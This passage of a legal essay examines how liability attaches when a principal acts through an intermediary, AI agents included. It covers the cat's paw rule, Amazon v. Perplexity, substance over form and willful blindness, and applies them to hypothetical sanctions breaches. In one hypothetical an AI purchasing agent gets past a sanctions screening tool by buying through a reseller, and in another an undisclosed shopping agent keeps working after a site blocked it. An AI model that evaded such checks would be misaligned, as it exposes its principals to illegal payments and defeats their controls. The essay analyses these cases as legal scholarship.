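The "cat's paw" rule deals with an intermediary who makes a genuine decision. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors resented the time Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, spent on duty as an army reservist. One gave him a disciplinary warning and the other reported that he had disobeyed it. A human resources executive who did not share their hostility reviewed his file and fired him. The US Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of such hostility, intending to get the employee fired, and that act is a proximate cause of the dismissal. The executive's use of her own judgment did not automatically prevent the supervisors' acts from being a proximate cause.

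A manager who fed false complaints into an automated personnel system would be doing much the same thing as the supervisors in *Staub*. The case suggests that a principal does not escape liability merely because an AI agent weighed the options before acting. But those supervisors intended the dismissal, whereas someone who gives an AI agent a target and does not care how the agent reaches it has not clearly intended anything unlawful.

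### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, a US appeals court became the first to decide whose act it is when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and chose not to use a "user-agent string," a label the browser could have sent to show Amazon that an AI agent was active.

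Amazon blocked the Assistant, but the block stopped working. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, accusing the company of refusing to operate transparently and telling it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A private company can also sue under the act if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

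The outcome depended on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out step by step:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
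4. Perplexity's servers send back directions for using the page.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but the requests come from the shopper's machine, inside the shopper's account.

#### The district court

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, on March 9, 2026. She thought it a close question. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had given Power their passwords, but Power carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. It compared Power to a man who borrows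 a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which doesn't have to let him in just because his friend gave permission.

On this view, the Assistant was a visitor sent by Perplexity. It had the shopper's permission, but Amazon had refused to give its own. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect.

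#### The appeal

In August, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The panel pointed out that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization and had assumed without discussion that Power was the one accessing Facebook. In this case, the parties disputed whether Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon. Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the panel took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly, since its servers never communicated with Amazon's.

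The panel then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the Assistant. It held that the Assistant itself could not be the one accessing them, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

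Under current law, it is hard to dispute that the Assistant is a tool, but that does not explain why it counts as the user's tool rather than Perplexity's. Perplexity's servers determined the steps for carrying out the task the user set. Amazon had argued that the servers were not passive, and the panel found that the Assistant depended on both the user and the servers. The panel's choice is more striking on the California claim, because that statute also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Sending the instructions that move a browser from page to page looks much like causing access. The panel replied that the question was still which person accessed the site or caused the access, and again answered that it was the user.

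The court had another reason for preferring the narrow reading. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and the CFAA's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were the intruder, its users could face prosecution for conspiring with it or for aiding and abetting it, and they doubted that Congress had wanted that.

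This concern for users is in tension with the result, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, any crime in that access is the user's own. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in a comment on McCarthy's post where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. Their best defense is that they were authorized. They had valid accounts and passwords, and Wu argues from *Van Buren* that Amazon was objecting only to their choice of software. The panel did not decide whether users were authorized, because it ruled only on "access." It added that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. A breach of those terms would usually lead to a contract dispute rather than a criminal charge.

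#### The limits of the ruling

The judges ruled only on "access" under the two statutes and on the record before them, and stressed that they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort, and whether, on different facts, its control over the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Many AI agents already work differently. Wu notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer, so its requests to a website do not start from the user's machine. A shopper who gave it the same errand might get the opposite legal result without noticing a difference. Wu would drop the technical test and ask whose errand the agent was running. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would share the user's authorization, and would lose it by using the session for its own purposes,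 such as collecting data for another product. This test reflects the purpose of the visit better than one based on the location of a server. It also favors providers, because a provider that knows a site has banned its agent keeps the user's authorization as long as it sticks to the errand.

For now, the technical test gives providers a reason to build agents that run through users' browsers and devices. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites that their tools use, and Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects more agents that run on the user's side. This design can have good reasons, including privacy, but it also places the user between the provider and the website, so that access legally becomes the user's act. Providers could use this to shift responsibility onto the user,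 who is the agent's principal, whereas responsibility laundering usually shifts it from the principal to the agent.

#### Later proceedings

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, with support from the Software & Information Industry Association. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the trade group argued the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. The court denied Amazon's request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the district court.

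In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This is only an allegation, but the panel relied so heavily on what the servers do that a different account of them could reopen the question of access. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

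#### The act and the knowledge in different places

Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity that the Assistant was not welcome, and Perplexity decided not to identify it. A typical shopper knew none of this and had asked for something like a phone charger. The panel attributed the act to the shopper, but Perplexity had most of the knowledge. If an offense requires the same defendant to have both acted and known, the shopper may have a defense for lack of knowledge, and Perplexity may have one because it did not commit the act.

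The innocent-agent doctrine addresses this split, and a prosecutor could try to use it against a provider. The shopper would be like the unsuspecting nurse, and the provider would be the one who "willfully causes an act to be done" under section 2(b). But the nurse would never have injected the poison without the doctor's trick, while the shopper meant to visit Amazon anyway. The panel's treatment of the word "causes" in the California statute does not help the prosecutor either. Section 2(b) is also a rule of criminal law, so it gives a private company like Amazon no claim of its own.

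Amazon has found a more practical way to bring act and knowledge together, by telling the user. In September it also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and people who sent Muse to shop there began to see a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Anyone who reads the notice and finds a way to continue can no longer claim not to have known. This works when the victim is a website that can put up a notice, but a sanctions authority has no chance to warn the user when an AI agent is about to pay a listed supplier.

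### Attribution in the four test cases

The payment is fairly easy to attribute in all four versions of the purchase. The money left the company's account through a tool the company was using for its own business, and nobody else had asked for the parts. Both the *Restatement* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* support attributing the payment to the user, here the company. The provider's servers may have selected each step, but Perplexity's did too.

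In the ordered breach, attributing the payment to the manager is nearly enough to establish liability. The manager named the supplier and wanted it paid, so a prosecutor can treat the payment as the manager's direct act or rely on section 2(b). A statute limited to acting through "another person" does not protect the manager, because someone who uses a tool acts directly. The manager is also an employee acting for the company, so the company is liable too.

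The results-only instruction is harder because the answer depends on how the act is described. The manager certainly caused a purchase. It is less clear that the manager willfully caused a payment to a sanctioned supplier, since the instruction mentioned no supplier and the agent found this one itself. The agent's choice does not break the chain of causation, and the manager knew that a lawful purchase at that price and deadline was unlikely, so could foresee a breach. But thinking a result likely is not the same as intending it, and the Supreme Court required intent from the supervisors in *Staub*.

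This case would have been easier to prosecute if a human clerk had placed the order, because the clerk would have had to learn the supplier's name. If the clerk knew that the supplier was listed, that knowledge would count as the company's, even if nobody could prove anything against the manager. Replacing the clerk with an AI agent does not improve the manager's legal position, but it removes the employee whose guilt would have been attributed to the company.

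This loss is most of the problem in the avoided knowledge case. US courts have sometimes added together what several employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. But that approach requires employees to have known at least some of the relevant facts. Nobody at the company learned whom the agent paid, and with the logs off there may be no record for anyone to have overlooked. The payment is the company's act, but a prosecutor would have to find the mental element in the decision to switch off the screening tool and the logs.

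The unforeseen breach resembles *Hilton Hotels*, but the result is the opposite. A human clerk who knowingly got around the screening tool by ordering through a reseller would be guilty, and so would the company, despite its instructions to buy only from lawful sellers. With an AI agent, the payment is still the company's act, but no human had the guilty mind, so a prosecutor could charge only offenses that require carelessness or no fault at all. The company escapes because no employee was involved, whatever precautions it took. *Hilton Hotels* is a harsh rule, so this result may well seem fairer to a company that took precautions, but a company that took none and never thought about sanctions could escape an offense requiring knowledge in the same way.

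## Substance over form: looking past the arrangement on paper

A principal can use an intermediary to disguise what kind of transaction took place as well as who carried it out, for example by making a dividend look like a sale of shares, or a purchase for one person look like a purchase by another. Under the doctrine of substance over form, courts apply the law to what an arrangement does, regardless of how the parties describe it on paper. Judges developed the doctrine mostly in tax cases, because a company costs little to set up and can save its owner a great deal of tax even if it does no business.

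### The six-day company

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. In 1928 she had a chance to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit. If United had sold them, it would have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed a surtax when United paid her the proceeds as a dividend. She took another route:

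1. On September 18, she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24, Averill dissolved and handed the Monitor shares to Gregory, its only shareholder.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Under the tax code, shareholders owed nothing on shares they received in a "reorganization." The definition covered a transfer of assets from one company to another if the same owners controlled the second company afterward. Gregory therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, which was the $133,333.33 she received minus $57,325.45 for the cost of her shares. At the capital gains rate of 12.5 percent, her tax was about $9,500. The tax commissioner ignored Averill and treated the whole amount as a dividend from United, which was subject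 to a surtax of up to 20 percent. The Court gave no figure for the resulting tax but called it "much larger."

Gregory first won before the Board of Tax Appeals, which reasoned that her purpose was irrelevant because Averill was a real company and every transfer had really happened. The Board added that such a detailed statute left little room for interpretation. The Second Circuit reversed in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that wanting to avoid tax does not disqualify an otherwise eligible transaction. But he reasoned that the facts could fit every word of a definition and still not be what Congress meant.

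The Supreme Court took the same view. It set Gregory's motive aside and looked at what had happened. Averill was a valid company, but it was created to carry the shares to her and had "no other function." A reorganization meant reorganizing a business, which she hadn't done. The Court held that she owed the tax without having to find that she had lied or had known that the plan would fail.

### Shams, steps and conduits

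Later courts developed several overlapping doctrines from *Gregory*. One concerns sham transactions, which take two forms. In a factual sham, the documents describe something that never happened, such as a backdated sale. In an economic sham, the transaction took place but changed nothing except somebody's tax. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), a man bought $4 million of annuity bonds with money he borrowed from the insurance company that sold them. In the first year he paid the company $140,000 in interest, borrowed $99,000 of it back, and claimed a deduction for the interest. The Supreme Court refused the deduction because he had nothing of substance to gain apart from it.

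The step-transaction doctrine lets a court treat several formally separate steps as one. Courts use three tests:

- *Binding commitment:* when the first step took place, someone was already legally bound to take the later ones.
- *End result:* the parties planned the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction with a particular outcome.
- *Mutual interdependence:* the steps depended on one another so closely that any one of them would have been pointless without the rest.

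Gregory's plan meets the second and third tests, since nobody would otherwise create a company for six days. It might well fail the first, because she controlled every company involved and did not need to promise anyone anything.

A third tool deals with conduits, which are intermediaries that only pass something along. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company had negotiated the sale of its apartment building when it learned how much tax it would owe. It gave the building to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated the company as the seller. In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.*, five years later, the buyer also got the property from shareholders, but the Court accepted that they had really made the sale. The company had refused to sell its equipment, and the shareholders had then offered to acquire it and sell it themselves.

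*Aiken Industries v. Commissioner* (1971) gives the most useful definition of a conduit. A US company owed $2.25 million, at 4 percent interest, to a Bahamian company in the same group. The US taxed interest paid to the Bahamas at 30 percent, but a treaty exempted interest "received by" a Honduran company. The Bahamian company therefore transferred the loan to a Honduran affiliate in exchange for the affiliate's own notes for the same amount at the same rate. The affiliate had to pass on all the interest from the US to the Bahamian company, so it could never make a profit. The Tax Court held that a company "receives" interest only if it gets the money as its own and controls what happens to it. The affiliate did neither, so it was a conduit, and the group lost an exemption worth about $27,000 a year.

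### The economic substance test and its penalty

Courts disagreed for decades about whether a transaction needed both a real economic effect and a business purpose, or only one of them. Congress settled the point in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both parts of a test:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
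- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court found that an insurance arrangement failed both parts of the test. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own medical businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and small insurers could choose to pay no tax on premiums up to a limit ($1.2 million a year for most of the period). His businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million. They also kept their ordinary commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. About half of the premiums went into a pool with other insurers, and much of that money came back within a year. Patel's assistant emailed to ask for "the max" they could pay in, and the court observed that it is odd for a customer to try to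 maximize his own costs.

The penalty is only a civil one, set at 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or an enhanced 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return. Taxpayers can avoid most similar penalties by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but not this one. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that practitioners therefore call it a strict-liability penalty. Even a taxpayer with no bad purpose can incur it, because a transaction that changes nothing fails the first part of the test regardless of intent. According to Forvis Mazars' *Economic Substance Doctrine After Codification Key Cases* (2026), a court also upheld the enhanced penalty in *Kadau*, another insurance case.

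### Britain and the European Union

British judges were at first much more willing to accept the paperwork. In *IRC v Duke of Westminster* (1936), the Duke had signed deeds promising weekly payments to his gardener and other staff. He could deduct these payments, but not wages, from his income for surtax. Letters to the staff made clear that he expected them to accept correspondingly lower wages. The House of Lords allowed the deduction because the deeds created real obligations that would continue even if an employee stopped working for him.

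The Lords changed course in *Ramsay v IRC* (1981). A farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It made two equal loans, then raised the interest rate on one and lowered it on the other, so that one loan gained the value the other lost. The company claimed the loss on one loan and argued that the gain on the other was exempt. The Lords viewed the steps together and found no real loss. They did not overrule *Westminster*, but held that it does not oblige a court to look at each document in isolation. Later British judges have treated *Ramsay* mainly as a way of reading tax statutes in light of their purpose.

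Britain added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It applies to arrangements with tax avoidance as a main purpose, if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action." Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. To have a scheme struck down, the tax authority must show that no reasonable person could defend it, not just that the judge finds it unreasonable. The test therefore catches only flagrant schemes, and taxpayers have a fairly good idea of what to avoid.

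EU law also has a general principle against abuse, which the Court of Justice applied to pass-through companies in *N Luxembourg 1* (2019). Under an EU directive, Danish companies could pay interest to companies in other member states without deducting Danish tax. The Danish authorities argued that the recipients were passing the money on to owners who did not qualify. The Court held that member states must refuse the exemption in cases of abuse, even without a national rule to that effect. Signs of a pass-through company include passing on nearly all the interest soon after receiving it, making little profit, and having no real staff or premises. The company need not have promised to pass the money on, if in practice it was never free to use it. Abuse still requires an intention to obtain the advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

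### Where the doctrine stops

It is hard for a court to disregard an intermediary that has its own stake in the transaction. In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), banking regulations prevented an Arkansas bank from financing a new headquarters as it had planned. Frank Lyon, a home-furnishings distributor, bought the building and leased it back to the bank. The rent covered Lyon's mortgage payments, so the government argued that Lyon was a conduit and could not claim the owner's deductions. The Supreme Court disagreed. Lyon had put in $500,000 of its own money and was personally liable for a mortgage of about $7.1 million, which it would have had to repay even if the bank failed.

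A legislature may also grant a tax benefit based on form alone. Congress created a type of export company that need not do anything except reduce its owners' taxes, and a retirement account whose investments grow tax-free. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), a family combined the two and moved more than $5 million into its sons' accounts. The Sixth Circuit allowed this because the family had used both devices as the tax code permitted, whether or not Congress had overlooked the combination.

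Judges now disagree about when section 7701(o) applies, because Congress limited it to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant" without defining relevance. The Tax Court held in *Patel* that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test. It decided relevance by comparing Patel's insurers with those in earlier cases, and found a close match in a company that had insured itself through a thinly funded Bermuda subsidiary.

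The Tenth Circuit took a broader approach in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, expected a $2.4 billion gain from selling its interest in a Belgian business to its own British parent. Before the sale, in December 2018, it took three steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. These steps let it treat the gain as a dividend and deduct all of it, and a mismatch in the 2017 tax law kept the paper earnings from being taxed. The company admitted that the steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued only that the doctrine was irrelevant because it had followed the tax code to the letter and used ordinary business steps.

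Two of the three judges rejected this argument on April 21. They held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine helps courts interpret particular words that depend on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness," and that *Gregory* was about the word "reorganization." She accused the majority of giving the government "a blank check." The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* supported a rehearing and called the relevance requirement a "guardrail." On August 17, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting.

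This dispute affects how widely courts can apply the doctrine. If the majority is right, courts have a general power to disregard hollow arrangements, and might use it against laundering in other fields. On Judge Eid's view, they need a word in the rule, such as "buyer" or "received," that they can read as referring to the real party. Her version is easier to extend to criminal law, where judges are reluctant to punish anyone for defeating a statute's purpose without breaking its terms.

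### A straw buyer

The Supreme Court also looked past the arrangement on paper in a criminal case, *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski offered to buy a pistol for his uncle, who sent him a check for $400. At the gun shop, Abramski filled in a federal form that asked whether he was the "actual" buyer and stated that he was not if he was buying for someone else. He answered yes. Both men could legally own a gun, and the uncle later passed his own background check. The Court held that Abramski was still guilty of making a false statement.

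Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the uncle was the true buyer. Federal law requires a dealer to see the buyer in person, verify the buyer's identity and run a background check. If the person at the counter always counted as the buyer, someone with a criminal record could evade these checks by sending a friend. She added that courts routinely ignore artifice, even in criminal cases, when they identify the parties to a transaction.

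Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, relied on ordinary language. If a father gave his son $10 to fetch milk and eggs, he argued, nobody would say that the store had sold them to the father. He added that the statute let people buy guns as gifts or resell them, so Congress had not tried to follow every gun to its final owner. The government had also once taken the view that a person could buy a gun for someone else who was legally allowed to own one. Scalia thought the statute was at worst ambiguous, so the rule of lenity required a ruling for Abramski.

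The majority better explains why dealers run the checks, but the dissent's point about language is serious when a conviction can mean prison. Looking past Abramski to his uncle established only that Abramski's statement was false. Abramski himself supplied the mental element, because he knew whom he was buying for when he answered the question. He was also both the intermediary and the person convicted. If an AI agent had filled in the form, prosecutors would have had no straw buyer to charge and would have had to show that the uncle knowingly caused the false answer.

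### Is an AI agent a conduit?

In these cases, courts look mainly at who controls the intermediary, who benefits from what it does, and whether it has a function of its own.

An AI agent resembles Averill in how it is controlled. The principal chooses the goal, grants access to the bank account and can shut the agent down. The provider also has some control, through training and standing instructions, whereas Gregory shared control with nobody. The agent is an even purer conduit for benefits than the Honduran company, because it owns nothing and anything it obtains goes to somebody else. The machine parts go to the company that wanted them.

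The difficulty is deciding what function an agent serves. Some agents only relay instructions. Suppose a manager tells one agent to instruct a second, which instructs a third to pay a supplier the manager has named. The extra agents serve no more purpose than Averill did, and a court could treat the chain as a single payment under either the end-result or the interdependence test. If courts didn't do this, a manager could make a simple order look complicated by adding agents.

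An agent that searches a market, compares offers and negotiates does real work. Buying parts through it would easily pass a test like the one in section 7701(o), because the company gets parts it needs and uses the agent for an ordinary business reason, to save labor. The delegation is not a sham, even if the purchase turns out to be illegal.

Lyon had its own money at risk, and the shareholders in *Cumberland* were selling for themselves. An AI agent risks nothing and wants nothing from the deal on its own account, so one could argue that its choices don't count and its discretion is really the principal's. This is a good argument for attributing the purchase to the company, but it adds little because courts can already do that by treating the agent as the company's tool.

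Substance over form also does not establish what anyone knew. A court applying it disregards an intermediary and looks at what remains. Without Averill, the Monitor shares still went from United to Gregory, which is a dividend. Without the Honduran affiliate, the interest still went from the US to the Bahamas. But if the court disregards an AI agent that chose a supplier on its own, no one is left who made that choice. To convict the manager of knowingly paying a sanctioned supplier, the court would have to invent a decision that the manager never made.

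Tax law has the same limit. A court can recharacterize a transaction and make the taxpayer pay the tax due, because people owe tax whether or not they are at fault. But criminal tax evasion requires willfulness, and in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law can be a defense even if it is unreasonable. Substance over form can also help a defendant. In *Boulware v. United States* (2008), the Court let a man accused of evasion argue that money he had taken from his company was in substance a return of his investment, on which he might owe no tax.

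An agent's discretion can, however, make no difference to the result. A manager might set a price and deadline that only one supplier, a sanctioned one, can meet. The agent still searches the market and negotiates, but it can reach only one result, and its apparent choice adds no more than Averill did. An investigator can test for this more easily than with a human clerk, by running the same agent on the same instruction many times. If it chooses the sanctioned supplier in 98 runs out of 100, the instruction practically determined the result, whereas 10 out of 100 would show that the agent's choice mattered. The test needs the original version of the agent and a good reconstruction of the market, but the provider may have retired that version and prices may have changed. Even a perfect test would show only what the instruction made likely, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the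 manager knew the likely result.

### Fair notice and lenity

People should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. A doctrine that can override the literal terms of a rule makes this harder, and a strict-liability penalty makes the uncertainty more expensive. Dissenting from the refusal to rehear *Liberty Global*, Judge Eid complained that the majority's standard left taxpayers dependent on courts and the government for clarity.

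This objection is fairly weak for elaborate schemes, which people don't enter into by accident. Liberty Global's plan went through sixteen versions, and before it was finished, its executives had heard that new regulations might close the loophole retroactively. Losing a tax advantage is also less serious than being punished. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000) that making a company repay an export subsidy after an abuse was not a penalty, and so did not need the clear legal basis that a penalty would.

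The objection is much stronger for AI agents, because delegating to them is ordinary. If courts could label a delegation a sham whenever it ended badly, managers would have little idea how much freedom they could safely give an agent. In one AI case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges have already relied on lenity to read "access" narrowly. *Abramski* is little help to a prosecutor here, because the majority found the gun statute clear enough for lenity not to apply, and the form had warned Abramski in plain words.

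A test like Britain's double reasonableness would reduce the problem. A court would ask whether any reasonable person could defend how the principal had delegated. Giving a purchasing agent a price and a deadline would usually pass, because managers do the same with human buyers. Switching off a screening tool in a market with known sanctioned sellers would probably fail. But a legislature would have to enact such a test, and rules that ban arrangements by their purpose raise further questions.

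### Substance over form in the four test cases

In the ordered breach, the agent passes on the manager's decision, and substance over form treats the transaction as a payment by the company to the supplier the manager named. The doctrine is hardly needed here, because the manager is already liable as the direct perpetrator. It becomes useful if the manager adds shell companies or further agents to hide the payment's route. The US Treasury's sanctions office has issued its own advisory on sham transactions.

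The outcome under the results-only instruction depends on how much choice the agent had. If several lawful suppliers could have met the price and deadline with some effort, the delegation was genuine and its substance matches its form. If only the sanctioned supplier could meet them, the instruction was in substance an order to buy from it. This helps a prosecutor describe the manager's conduct but doesn't prove the manager's knowledge.

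The avoided knowledge case has a different gap between form and substance. The company might show investigators its contract for an agent with a screening tool as evidence of care, but a court should give the contract no weight because the tool was off. The court could also borrow the second part of the economic substance test and ask what substantial purpose the company had for switching off the tool and the logs, apart from not finding out whom it was paying. If the company has no good answer, that is evidence that it switched them off to avoid finding out. Treating its suspicion as knowledge would still require a separate doctrine.

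In the unforeseen breach, the reseller is the intermediary to look through. If it had no real business in the deal, it was a conduit in the *Aiken* sense, and the company in substance paid a supplier it was not allowed to pay. The agent's arrangement was much like Gregory's, with a go-between that served mainly to get past a rule. Gregory knew what Averill was for, whereas nobody at this company knew about the reseller's role until afterward. Substance over form therefore exposes the company, despite its precautions, to any rule that imposes strict liability for the payment.

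## Willful blindness: when choosing not to know counts as knowing

By looking through an arrangement to its substance, a court can establish that a company paid a sanctioned supplier, but not that anyone there knew it. Many offenses require knowledge, which gives a principal a reason to stay ignorant. The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to remove that reason. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In a classic example, an innkeeper believes guests are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in. English judges began to develop the doctrine in the 1860s.

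### From a Tijuana bar to a deep fryer

The leading American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right." Jewell took the job. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space that he could not explain, but he did not investigate further. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

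The charges required Jewell to have acted "knowingly," and he testified he had not known about the drugs. The trial judge told the jurors they could still convict if Jewell's ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. They added that many couriers can truthfully say they never knew for sure what was in the car, and that if this were a defense, drug traffickers "would make the most of it."

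Judge Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, imagined a child who is given a gift-wrapped package by his mother and decides to take it home without learning what is inside. The child is avoiding the truth on purpose, but he is innocent because he has no reason to suspect drugs. Kennedy would have required the jury to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and to acquit him if he actually believed that it did not. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both requirements. It also excludes defendants who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

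The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) concerned a deep fryer with a cool exterior, patented by the French company SEB. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market, and Pentalpha's chief executive knew that such products usually lack them. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that its fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the product.

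SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. The Court held that this kind of liability requires knowledge of the infringement, and Pentalpha said that it had not known about the patent until April 1998. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court found that standard too loose and replaced it with two requirements:

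1. The defendant personally thinks it highly probable that the fact is true.
2. The defendant deliberately does something to keep from finding out.

Pentalpha still lost. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability." In effect, Pentalpha had used the lawyer as an intermediary to keep itself ignorant. The case was civil, but the Court took the test from criminal law, and appeals courts have since used it in criminal cases. Courts still apply the doctrine regularly. LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 decision that upheld a willful blindness instruction in the case of a chiropractor who had defrauded Medicare.

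### Why carelessness is not enough

The Supreme Court meant willful blindness to be harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. For a buyer paying a supplier on a sanctions list, it falls between knowledge and recklessness:

| State of mind | What the buyer believes | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The supplier is on the list | Pays |
| Willful blindness | The supplier is very probably on the list | Takes steps to avoid finding out, and pays |
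| Recklessness | There is a substantial and unjustified risk that the supplier is on the list | Pays anyway |
| Negligence | Nothing in particular, though a careful buyer would have seen the risk | Pays |

In the Seventh Circuit case *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), a gambler named Nicholas Janis rented a house to an acquaintance from a gambling organization and asked no questions. The organization used the house to take bets by phone. The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich instruction," which allowed it to infer that Janis knew about the gambling if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Prosecutors pointed out that the house was just off his route to work, so he could easily have driven past to see what was going on.

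Judge Richard Posner ruled that the trial judge should not have given the ostrich instruction, which is meant for people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. Janis had merely lacked curiosity and "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him." The case would have been different if the house had been on his route and he had taken a detour to avoid seeing it. Posner accepted that avoidance can also be purely psychological, when someone cuts off their normal curiosity by an effort of will, but he found no evidence of that either. He didn't say how a jury could tell such an effort from a simple lack of interest.

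Later decisions from the same court have both upheld and rejected the instruction. Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) reports that in *United States v. Inglese*, the instruction was justified because two gun sellers faced signs that customers were buying guns for other people and asked no follow-up questions. In *U.S. v. Macias* (Illinois State Bar Association), the defendant had transported money without asking where it came from, but the instruction was an error. He had taken no steps to avoid finding out, and his job did not require him to know. The second reason could help someone who uses an AI agent, since people delegate to agents partly so they don't have to follow every detail.

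### Bribes at one remove

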